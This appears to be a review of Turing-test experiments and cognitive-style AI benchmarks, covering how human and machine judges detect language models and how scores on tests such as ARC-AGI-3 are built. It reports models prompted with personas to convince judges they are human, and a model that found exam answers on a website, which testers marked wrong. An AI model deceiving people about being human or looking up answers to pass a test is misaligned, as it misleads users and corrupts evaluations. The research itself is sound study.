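The judges' verdicts on GPT-4.5 were wrong 73 percent of the time, so reversing them all would have identified the machine 73 percent of the time. Their verdicts on ELIZA were right 77 percent of the time without reversal. By this measure, the judges separated GPT-4.5 from people almost as sharply as they separated ELIZA from people, but they misread the difference they noticed.

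Judges picked the machine as the human 73 percent of the time, and they could not have preferred it so consistently unless its messages differed from people's. "Judges cannot tell" is therefore a poor description of the result, although they did fail to identify the human and could not have known to reverse their verdicts, because nobody told them the answers between rounds. A judge that knew what to look for might exploit the difference, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has since given the same transcripts to machine judges.

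Llama's 56 percent win rate is more consistent with judges being unable to tell it from a human, but it averages two groups with different results. Llama won 45 percent of its games with undergraduates, which is close to half, and 65 percent with people from Prolific, who clearly picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. A rate near 50 percent can arise because no judge sees a difference, or because some judges lean toward the model and others toward the human.

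Whether a model passes also depends on the pass mark. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below half, which is easier to achieve in a small experiment. GPT-4.5 with the bare prompt won 42 percent of its 76 games on Prolific, which was not significantly below half, so it passed there and clearly failed only with the undergraduates.

Jones and Bergen considered whether beating real people should count as a failure, since the game is supposed to test whether the players are indistinguishable. They think not, because people also vary. One person might seem more human than another because of their personality or way of writing, and GPT-4.5 may resemble an unusually convincing person. This defence is reasonable, but it means that GPT-4.5 passed by being convincing rather than indistinguishable, since a person who won 73 percent of these games would also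 stand out from other people. The experiment included no games between two humans, which would have shown how often the most convincing people win, and hence whether GPT-4.5 is within the human range.

In the two-player version, the judge talks to one hidden player and says whether it is human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used this version. Judges said "human" in 54 percent of conversations with GPT-4, 22 percent with ELIZA and 67 percent with real people. Because judges can say "human" as often as they like, 50 percent has no special meaning in this version. GPT-4's rate should instead be compared with the rate for real people, and it was 13 percentage points lower.

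### Other judges, other results

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. They argue that earlier experiments had not followed Turing's instructions faithfully. Their judges had no time limit and identified GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, in 36 of 37 games. The team also ran the game in which a man imitates a woman, because Turing wanted its error rate to be the standard. Judges were wrong in 21 of those 37 games. To do as well as the man, GPT-4 Turbo would have had to fool judges in about 21 games, but it fooled them in one.

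This test is more faithful to Turing's comparison than the San Diego one, and it is strong evidence that GPT-4 Turbo, as the team set it up, could not play the game. It is weaker evidence about other models, because in San Diego GPT-4o with the bare prompt also lost about four games in five, while models with the persona prompt did far better.

A Finnish experiment published in September 2026 suggests that the missing time limit does not explain the difference. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran games of 30 to 100 minutes with no limit, and their judges still did no better than chance. The choice of model and its instructions probably matter more, although no experiment has varied these factors one at a time across the whole set.

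Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the machine, ChatGPT 5.2, would fail. Models learn from much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In earlier imitation games played only by people, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

Thirty-six people completed the experiment, each acting as a judge and as a hidden player for someone else. The judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from the model, and said which was human and why. Judges gave a final verdict after about five questions on average. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. This is too few games to rule out that judges like these are right about two thirds of the time. But the verdicts on individual questions make a rate that high unlikely, since 66 were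 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided.

Colloquial Finnish misled many judges. In 23 rounds they took it as the mark of a human, and they were right in only 2 and wrong in 15. One judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves, and chose as human the answer with a missing comma and a colloquial verb over one that recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. In earlier games between people, language had been the most reliable way to expose an outsider. The judges in these rounds knew Finnish perfectly well but misjudged what a model could do with it.

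The software also gave the model a target length based on the other player's answer. This stopped judges from using length as a clue, but Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that it may have helped the model.

Expert knowledge helped the judges more in a pilot study of rock climbers. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, invited experienced climbers to ask any questions they thought would distinguish a fellow climber from ChatGPT-4. The model passed on several subjects, including slang and factual knowledge, but could not talk convincingly about bodily experience, such as fear on the rock. This seems to conflict with the San Diego results, where questions about human experience were among the least effective. The likely reason is that almost anyone can describe falling in love in familiar phrases, while a climber can check an account of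 fear against years of climbing. ChatGPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might do better.

Segersven and Henttonen conclude that at least four things shape any result: the model's competence in the domain, its prompt, the signs of membership that the judges share, and the judges' knowledge of AI. The judges' motivation probably matters too. The San Diego students received course credit, the Prolific judges were paid, and the Finns entered a draw for four €50 gift cards. None of these rewards gave judges much reason to try hard to be right.

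### Proposals for a harder game

Some proposed versions of the test would use longer conversations and more demanding judges. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) describes a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor over whether a computer will pass by 2029. According to the rules quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece. The interviews total 24 hours, compared with five minutes for a San Diego game.

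The forecasting site Metaculus proposed a more recent version of the game, lasting at least two hours, in *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Informed" means that the judges and the human players all have expert knowledge of AI and of how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges try in earnest to expose the machine and the human players to show that they are human. In October 2025, forecasters on the site estimated that an AI would first pass in May 2029.

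The test has strict conditions but a lenient pass mark. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human players. With five human players, it could pass even if half the judges ranked it last, whereas a machine indistinguishable from the humans would be ranked last by only about one judge in six. A pass would therefore show that experts often fail to identify the machine, but not that they cannot tell the difference.

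Experts might not do much better. In San Diego, judges' ratings of their own knowledge of language models did not consistently predict their accuracy. But those judges were ordinary participants, and specific techniques seem to matter more than general familiarity. In both Finland and San Diego, judges who probed for the known weaknesses of models did comparatively well. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts, paying for correct verdicts and letting judges practise with feedback. Feedback might be especially useful, since judges would soon learn to stop treating slang as a sign that someone is human.

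Robert French, who already thought the standard game was too hard, argued in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) that a stronger version is unnecessary. His argument is reasonable if the game is meant to test intelligence, because an expert who exposes a machine by asking about climbing has learned little about how intelligent it is. A harder game makes more sense as a test of how closely a machine can imitate people.

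### What the persona effect implies

The win rate measures how the model and its instructions perform together, and the researchers in San Diego wrote the instructions. GPT-4.5 lost clearly without a description of a character to play, but beat real people when given one that mentioned slang. The network was the same in both cases, so the win rate is hard to interpret as a measure of the model's cognition. That would mean GPT-4.5 has two very different levels of cognition depending on its prompt.

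Jones and Bergen do not think this undermines the pass. Every program needs some instructions, and a model without any would fail just by admitting that it was an AI. People's performance depends on instructions too, and Jones and Bergen suggest that the human players might have equalled GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

This reply is convincing about ability, because a model that can hold a humanlike conversation with the right prompt has that ability, even if it does poorly with another prompt. But the comparison with people is still uneven. Both prompts told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and people with the same goal needed no advice on how to sound human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so.

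The Finnish experiment casts doubt on the second part of that remark, at least for newer models. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model, asked it to suggest a prompt for a convincing imitator, and used its suggestion, adding only the instruction about length. The model proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone and tries to seem ordinary rather than clever or helpful. So when asked, it could work out much of what it takes to appear human. The researchers ran no games without the role prompt, so their results do not show whether ChatGPT 5.2 would have found the same approach during play.

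The prompt also shows why a pass reveals so little about how the player produces its answers. Its instructions permitted forgetting details and discouraged understanding everything too quickly. When a person forgets what they said ten minutes ago, their memory has failed. But the software gave ChatGPT 5.2 the earlier questions and its own answers at every turn, so if it replied that it had forgotten one of them, it still had the text. A judge could see the same vague reply in either case.

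## What human and machine judges can detect

Judges may be unable to tell a machine from a person because the machine's messages are so like a person's that no judge could do better than guess, or because the judges miss differences that exist. Only the first explanation would mean that the machine writes as people do.

Suppose people make a typo in 30 percent of their answers and a machine does so in 10 percent. A judge sees one answer, which is equally likely to come from either, and says "human" if it contains a typo and "machine" if it doesn't. This judge is right about 30 percent of the people's answers and 90 percent of the machine's, or 60 percent overall. A judge who never notices typos is right half the time, and one who thinks typos are a sign of a machine is right only 40 percent of the time. If the programmer makes the machine produce typos in 30 percent of its answers, all three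 judges score 50 percent, because typos are then equally common in both sets of answers.

A score of 50 percent is therefore ambiguous. The information may be missing, or a better judge might still find it, no matter how many have failed. One judge who reliably does better is enough to show that the information is there.

### Picking between two answers

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by comparing several kinds of judge on the same material. They used the Strange Stories test, in which people read short stories about characters who lie, joke, persuade or misunderstand each other, and then explain in their own words what a character was thinking or doing. GPT-4 and later GPT-5 answered the same questions without being told to sound human. The team paired each model's answers with human answers to the same story, producing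 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

More than 3,800 people served as judges, and each saw one pair of answers. Half had to pick the answer written by AI and half the answer written by a person, and all of them then explained their choice. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged, each comparing answers from its own generation of models with people's answers.

Zhao and colleagues kept only answers that earned full marks. Otherwise, judges could have used mistakes as a clue that a person wrote the answer, because in the GPT-4 set 119 of the model's 120 answers earned full marks, compared with 295 of 400 human answers.

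A judge's accuracy can also depend on habits that have nothing to do with the answers, such as a preference for whichever comes first. To separate the two, the team used signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception. For judges who must pick the AI answer, the hit rate H is how often they say "first" when the AI answer is first. The false-alarm rate F is how often they say "first" when it is second. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

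d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.25) is about −0.67. A judge who says "first" equally often in both cases has a d′ of zero, however strongly they favour the first position. The bias, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures that preference. It is zero for a judge who favours neither position and negative for a judge who favours the first.

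People picking out GPT-4's answers had a d′ of 1.36. Halving this and reversing the z step gives 75 percent correct for an unbiased judge. Many textbooks also divide d′ by √2 in two-choice tests, but Zhao and colleagues did not, so their figures are larger than they would be on that scale. The table gives the other results, with percentages calculated the same way in brackets.

| Judge and task | GPT-4 against people | GPT-5 against people |
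|---|---|---|
| People, picking the AI answer | 1.36 (75%) | 0.77 (65%) |
| People, picking the human answer | 1.10 (71%) | 0.27 (55%) |
| The model, picking the AI answer | 0.79 (65%) | 2.09 (85%) |
| The model, picking the human answer | −1.11 (29%) | 2.01 (84%) |

The percentages for GPT-5 as a judge are probably too low. The team calculated d′ for each pair from only eight judgements and adjusted perfect scores downwards, so no pair could score above about 2.6.

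People became much worse at the task between the two generations, while the models became much better. GPT-4 was a poor judge partly because it was biased. When it had to pick the AI answer, its d′ and c imply that it said "first" roughly 87 percent of the time when that was correct and 63 percent when it was not. It also tended to pick the longer answer, whether it was looking for the AI or the human. GPT-4's own answers were usually longer than people's, so this helped it find the AI answer but led it to the wrong one when it had to find the human answer.

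People comparing answers from GPT-5 and a person were right about 65 percent of the time when asked to pick the AI answer and 55 percent when asked to pick the human one, even though identifying either answer also identifies the other. The standard imitation game asks judges to pick the human, which may make their task harder.

### Missing or missed

Human judges' scores fell with GPT-5, even though its answers still contained most of the clues to their source. Zhao and colleagues tested for these clues by training a simple classifier on twelve features of the answers, including length, punctuation, typos, redundancy and conversational tone. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with an accuracy of 0.983 and from GPT-5's with an accuracy of 0.925. GPT-5 wrote more like people than GPT-4 did on these features, but most human judges missed the clues that remained.

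The comparison puts the human judges at a disadvantage, because the classifier learned from labelled pairs while each person judged a single pair with no practice. The gap between 92.5 percent and 55 percent is therefore weak evidence of how well people could learn to do this. The classifier's accuracy does show that people's poor results against GPT-5 were not due to a lack of clues.

Part of the reason seems to be that people were looking for an older kind of AI. They treated long answers as a sign of AI, which worked well against GPT-4. GPT-5's answers no longer stood out by their length, and the best clues were denser punctuation and fewer typos. People made little use of these clues and kept relying on length. Those who used chatbots at least a few times a week did give weight to punctuation and typos, and they were better at identifying GPT-5's answers. Similarly, some judges in the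 San Diego games took ELIZA for a human because it was ruder than they expected an AI system to be.

### Judges' explanations of their choices

Zhao and colleagues used the written explanations to compare the features judges named with those that predicted their choices. They scored the agreement from −1 to 1, where 1 means judges named the right features in the right proportions and direction, and −1 means they had every direction backwards.

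In the GPT-4 comparison, people scored 0.64 when picking the AI answer and 0.62 when picking the human one, while GPT-4 scored 0.10 and 0.18. GPT-5 scored 0.30 on both tasks, well below the people who judged the same answers. GPT-5 usually named features that it had used, but it was wrong about which label some of them led it to favor. For example, it wrote that greater detail suggested AI, although it was more likely to label the more detailed answer human.

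This result gives quantitative support to the doubt about asking ChatGPT why it had translated something as it did. GPT-5 was a far better judge than people, but its explanations were a less reliable guide to its judgements than people's were to theirs. Its explanations were not pure invention, because their agreement with its judgements was still above chance.

The exact size of the gap is less certain. The team estimated what judges used by fitting one statistical model to all their choices, in which the weight on detail is its effect when length and the other features stay the same. A judge who writes "it was more detailed" may not mean to hold length constant, so some honest explanations could have the wrong sign in the analysis. Each person also made only one choice, so the human scores describe the group as a whole, and some members may have had very little insight into their own reasons.

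### Rereading the San Diego games

The same question arises about GPT-4.5's 73 percent win rate in San Diego. *Inverse Turing Bench* used 557 pairs of conversations from those games to test whether machine judges could tell which of the two hidden players was human. The original judges were right in 55 percent of these games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 78 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76 percent. GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI writing largely by how predictable the wording is, was right in 89 percent when given only the hidden players' messages.

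Those messages therefore contained plenty of information that people had missed or misread. The persona prompt did not remove this information, but it misled any judge who relied on the messages' meaning and style.

| Judge | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|
| People | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |

GPTZero did about equally well with and without the persona. When a human was paired with ELIZA, however, it identified the human only 59 percent of the time, presumably because ELIZA's stock replies do not resemble a language model's output. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged these pairs correctly every time.

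The machine judges had some advantages. They read finished conversations with no time limit, while people had five minutes to think of questions and weigh the answers. The best machine judges were also newer than the models they were judging, and may have been trained on a lot of those models' writing. But they could not ask questions. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) calls a judge that only reads transcripts an "adjudicator", to distinguish it from an interrogator.

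In 1996, Stuart Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which a machine acts as the judge and passes if it can tell people from machines as well as human judges do. Watt thought this would reveal "naive psychology", the everyday ability to recognise minds and attribute thoughts to them. *Inverse Turing Bench* points out that GPTZero's success makes this doubtful, because a program can beat people at the task by measuring word patterns, without any model of minds. It would be more informative to ask whether a machine judge makes the same mistakes as people. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 do to some extent, since the persona that fooled people also made these models less accurate.

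Machine judges sometimes do worse than people. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine AI models judged spoken dialogues correctly 45 percent of the time on average, compared with 73 percent for people. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63 percent. Several models labelled most of the dialogues human, so a bias toward that answer may have contributed to their errors as much as poor audio processing did.

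### Captions, colours and eye movements

In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared people with machines on three language tasks and three vision tasks. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI agents, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most tests, the judge saw a single answer or part of a finished conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine.

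A 2025 manuscript of the same work, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, breaks the results down by task. The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of human answers that judges correctly called human, and the second is the share of machine answers they correctly called machine. The AI judges in the last column are simple classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on labelled answers.

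| Task | Human judges | Trained AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a picture in a sentence | 67% / 46% | 72% / 83% |
| Give a word associated with another word | 58% / 47% | Far better than people |
| Hold a conversation | 66% / 47% | 65% / 67% |
| Name the main colour in a picture | 55% / 61% | Worse than people |
| Name three objects in a picture | 53% / 63% | 90% / 72% |
| Look around a picture | 63% / 50% | 79% / 80% |

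The two figures for human judges average between 53 and 58 percent on every task, where guessing would give 50. The judges tended to answer "human" in the language tasks and "machine" when judging colours and objects. The classifiers did better than the human judges on every task except colour, but only slightly better on conversation, where they saw single sentences and people saw whole exchanges.

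Training accounts for some of this advantage. When Zhang and colleagues gave people feedback on a few dozen answers or fewer, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. When they retrained the classifiers on equally few examples, people did better on captions and colours and about as well on conversation, while the classifiers still did better on word associations, objects and eye movements. In those last three tasks, people seem to have missed clues that a simple program could learn from very little data.

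In a study by Zhang and colleagues, judges watched a moving circle trace where a person or a program had looked in a picture. When the circle replayed a person's eye movements over the wrong picture, judges were right only half the time, so most of them could not tell whether the eye movements made sense for the scene. Since people rarely see anyone else's eye movements plotted on a picture, they have little idea what normal ones look like.

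The chance to ask questions probably matters too. In ten short live conversations, judges who questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo side by side identified both correctly every time. Judges did not always succeed against Llama 3 with its safeguards disabled. Ten conversations are too few to give a reliable rate, and both models are now old.

### Fooling judges and scoring well

Zhang and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a system fooled judges and how well it scored on ordinary benchmarks. They compared the two directly on picture captions, which developers score automatically with metrics such as BLEU and CIDEr. The captioning system GIT scored higher than BLIP, but BLIP's captions passed as human more often. Other pairs of systems fooled judges about equally often despite different scores.

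BLEU and CIDEr give higher scores to captions that share words and phrases with captions people wrote. Even a benchmark based on human answers can therefore predict poorly whether judges will take an answer for a person's. The comparison included only about nine systems, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. In the object-naming task, however, the system that fooled people most often, Detectron, also did very well on the standard measures. It tended to name the objects that people notice first.

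A wrong answer can be a better imitation than a right one, as with the deliberate arithmetic mistakes in Turing's game. If a person mistakes a half-hidden dog in a picture for a wolf, a machine that also calls it a wolf has imitated the person perfectly.

### How the verdict depends on the judge

Whether a model passes can depend on the judge. GPT-5's answers nearly passed when people had to pick out the human answer, but clearly failed when GPT-5 was the judge. In the San Diego study, models given a persona fooled the human judges, but GPTZero detected them.

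Which machine seems most human can depend on the judge. Among the chatbots in Zhang and colleagues' conversation task, BlenderBot was the hardest for human judges to detect but the easiest for the trained classifier to detect. In conversations between two copies of BlenderBot, the human judges called it human 67 percent of the time, slightly more often than they called the people human in conversations between two humans.

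The best choice of judge depends on the purpose of the test. A test of whether a chatbot could deceive the public needs ordinary people as judges, even if a classifier could catch the chatbot. Researchers who want to know whether a machine behaves as people do should use the most sensitive judges available, including trained programs, and count the result as a match only if none of them can tell the machine from a person. Even then, the match would cover only the material those judges saw.

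### Whether detectable differences reveal cognition

A sensitive judge may detect differences that have little to do with thinking. GPT-5 could understand a story the same way a person does and still type more carefully. The two strongest clues in its answers were punctuation and typos, and Zhao and colleagues had already removed answers with faulty reasoning. A developer could probably weaken both clues with one sentence of instructions about commas and spelling, which would hardly change how the model infers a character's thoughts. The classifier's 92.5 percent is therefore good evidence that people missed something, but very weak evidence that GPT-5 reasons differently from them.

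The objection is much less convincing for some of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, because a word association or a path of glances contains no punctuation. Before the word-association test, the team reduced every answer to a single word in its basic form. Their classifiers then used the distance between the first word and the answer in a language model's numerical map of meanings. Several of the machines had chosen their answers by picking a word close to the first one on such a map, so in those cases the classifiers were detecting a trace of that method, which people presumably don't use.

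IVSN, a model of visual search, uses the target's appearance to decide where to look next in a picture. Its eye movements fooled human judges 57 percent of the time, and the trained classifier recognised only 52 percent of them as a machine's. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the model from using the target's appearance, people could easily tell its eye movements from a person's. This is better evidence about cognition than a count of commas, because the team knew which step they had removed and could see how the model's behaviour changed.

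Tasks without punctuation can still contain irrelevant clues. For example, the programs that named objects may have used a narrower vocabulary than people. The eye-movement programs followed a fixed rule against returning to places they had just looked at, and a classifier might detect the resulting regular spacing. A classifier that separates people from machines has detected some difference, but researchers need further evidence to connect that difference to the steps that produced the answers.

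Typos can also be evidence about cognition if researchers look at what kind they are. For example, when people recall digits, swaps between neighbouring digits suggest something about how they store the order. Zhao and colleagues counted spelling, grammar and punctuation errors together, which is enough to identify an author but loses most of the evidence about how that author works. Rmus and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training their classifier on process features such as the kind of error.

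## Capability benchmarks and profiles of cognitive abilities

Some recent capability benchmarks use terms from cognitive psychology, reporting scores for "memory", "reasoning" or "attention", but they still measure performance.

### From answers to a score

A benchmark needs items (questions or tasks), an answer key, and a rule for combining the results into a single number. Developers often test people on the same items, which gives a human baseline.

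Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, uses the simplest scoring method, the percentage of questions that a system answers correctly. Phan and colleagues, who introduced the exam in early 2025, reported a best score of 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools.

A summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows how much testers still have to decide when they run the exam. The summary, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the model scored 56.8 percent by reasoning alone and 64.7 percent when it could search the web and run code. A second Claude model graded the answers and checked the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had found an answer on a website about the exam. The testers marked confirmed cases as wrong.

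That rule is an exception because it makes the mark depend on where an answer came from. Otherwise, a system gets the same mark whether it remembers the answer, derives it, pieces it together from web pages or guesses it.

The answers may not even come from a single model. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, in about 8 percent of its tasks, Anthropic's safety software passed Claude Fable 5's work to an older model. Most of these tasks were scientific questions, including some from Humanity's Last Exam. This would be a problem for a psychologist who wanted to study a single mind, though it may not matter to a customer.

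### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) scores players on their moves as well as their results. Each of its "environments" is a small game on a grid of coloured cells. The player presses a key or selects a cell, sees what changes, and has to work out the rules and even the goal without instructions.

If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system's score for that level is

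(h / a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the person. A system that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 therefore gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A system that finishes all five with twice the human number of actions scores 25 percent, while one that equals the human number on the first four and never finishes the fifth scores 10/15, or 67 percent. The result is not the percentage of games that the system solved.

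The foundation states that people can solve 100 percent of the environments, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it. The human baseline, h, comes from roughly the middle performer among those who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who failed. OpenAI used the foundation's logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48 percent (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). A system could therefore beat the average tester with a score far below 100 percent.

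| System | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at launch | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100 percent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave the November scores on the standard setup in his newsletter.

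The two setups differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its private reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was losing its reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. As with the persona prompts in the imitation game, the same network's performance depended heavily on the software and instructions around it.

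### What the rises show about ability and process

These rises show large gains in ability. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score on the standard setup rose from under 1 percent to 79 percent in eight months. The foundation bases its official scores on private games designed to be unlike the public ones, so a model cannot get far by memorising examples. Tools probably explain only a small part of the rise on Humanity's Last Exam, since they added about 8 points for Mythos Preview.

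A developer could still prepare a model for a type of test without having seen the test. The foundation describes how a model could generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on its successful reasoning, millions of times, so that a new puzzle would closely resemble ones it had trained on. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, perhaps by accident. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)", correctly matching a number to its colour, although the prompt had not mentioned the colour code. This is good evidence that the model's training had included ARC puzzles, but it does not show how much they helped.

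The scores show much less about how a player solves a game. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions in the game, but not reasoning steps or tool use. One player might form a theory of the game and test it, while another writes a program that searches through thousands of possible moves. If both finish in 20 actions, they get the same score.

In the foundation's 2025 trial competition, which used a few early games, the winning entry scored 12.58 percent. It used a neural network to predict which actions would change the picture on the screen, and the foundation describes its method as exploring as widely as possible in the hope of hitting on a winning combination. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the main ARC-AGI-3 competition in December 2026 with 72.56 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly the same, 70.3 percent, on the standard setup, though with a different set of private games. The similar scores give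 no reason to think that a competition entry and a general-purpose language model play in the same way.

ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they could solve. Instead, GPT-6 Astra with the adapted setup used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This is an excellent benchmark result, but in a cognitive test the same difference would count as a mismatch with people.

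ARC Prize learned about Astra's methods by reading its replays and notes. Astra recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it invented during the game. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, then added others to handle combat and moving guards. These observations are far more informative about Astra's process than its score is, but they are incomplete because the adapted setup, which produced the best scores, preserves private reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read.

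In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomes the notes as evidence that the system builds symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he has long advocated. He adds that outsiders do not know how robust this ability is, and that little is known about how the system works.

### Benchmarks organised by mental ability

Some researchers want a profile of abilities in place of a single score. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose one for judging how close a system is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The team, from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

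- perception, or taking in information from the surroundings
- generation, or producing speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing a habit

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

To build a profile, testers would give the system many private tasks for each faculty. They would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The system's result for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. A system might, for example, do better than 90 percent of people at memory and 30 percent at social cognition.

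Many of the necessary tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests available for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and the profiles they present are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a public competition to build the missing tests.

The profile is a capability benchmark, although it uses cognitive vocabulary. Burnell and colleagues say they are concerned with what a system accomplishes, not how, and refer to Marr's distinction between levels of analysis. They do not separate short-term from long-term memory because that division may be specific to human brains. They also exclude a system's usual problem-solving strategies, which they class as "propensities" and leave for other tests.

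*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. Its ten domains, which include reasoning, memory and perception, come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. For instance, people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, so the theory groups both tests under a broader ability.

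A third framework starts from a theory of how people think. ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, explains behaviour through separate modules for jobs such as retrieving facts and pursuing goals. Cui, Jiang and colleagues, in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, adapted it for a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They list five capabilities:

- setting goals
- retrieving knowledge
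- carrying out procedures
- association and analogy
- monitoring one's own thinking

These divide into 16 operations, such as factual recall, deduction and error correction. Four cognitive science specialists judged which operation each item requires, and the team kept the items on which at least three agreed.

Cui and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for ignoring intermediate steps, but they score most of their own operations by accuracy. They break a complex task into smaller ones and mark each separately, which can locate a weakness more precisely. GPT-4.1, for example, got 88 percent on factual recall in English and 2 percent on finding a hidden rule. But a system can still reach the answer to a small task in more than one way.

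### CogGym and agreement with people

CogGym compares models' answers with people's instead of with a key of correct answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, collected 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers and gave them to 50 language models. Many of the questions are matters of judgement, such as how much blame someone deserves for an accident. The main score is R², the square of the correlation between a model's average answers and people's. An R² of 1 means the two sets of averages lie on a straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

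The best models reached 0.59 on experiments with text, 0.58 with images and 0.43 with video. When the team compared one half of the human participants with the other and corrected for the smaller samples, the figures were 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92. Larger models agreed with people more closely, but this agreement improved much more slowly than scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

Wu and colleagues argue against the idea that part of this gap arises because models are better than people. A model that gives a right answer people usually miss would agree with them less, but in the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people averaged 79 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 percent, a difference that could be chance. The model also agreed with people more in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Eleven experiments is a small sample, but most of the other experiments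 have no correct answers, so a model could not be more accurate than people on them.

CogGym is therefore a test of output match. It is closer to a cognitive test than the other benchmarks because human answers are the standard and a model does not score higher by outperforming people. But Wu and colleagues compare only answers, not response times. The software also does not yet support tasks in which each choice affects what comes next, so it cannot follow a participant through repeated trial and revision.

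Even a perfect R² does not mean that a model gives the same answers as people. A model that rated every action exactly ten points more blameworthy than people did would still have an R² of 1. The team also compared the full spread of answers. Because models give nearly the same answer each time, the team asked them to state how likely each response was. A model could do well on that measure by describing how people vary, even though its own answers hardly vary.

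The experiments could support stronger conclusions. Many change one detail of a story at a time to find out what people take into account, much as Sternberg varied the length of his lists to learn how people search their memory. If a model responded to the same details in the same way people do, that would be some evidence of a process match. Wu and colleagues leave that analysis for later work.

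### The case for scoring performance

Supporters of capability benchmarks defend scoring results without regard to how a system produced them. Burnell and colleagues point out that this lets researchers compare systems of any design without first settling how each one works. Researchers can agree that a system finished a level in 20 actions even if they disagree about whether it understood the game. Benchmarks are not fully objective, since someone has to choose the items and models often mark the open-ended answers, but they leave less room for dispute than a judge's impression of whether a system is human.

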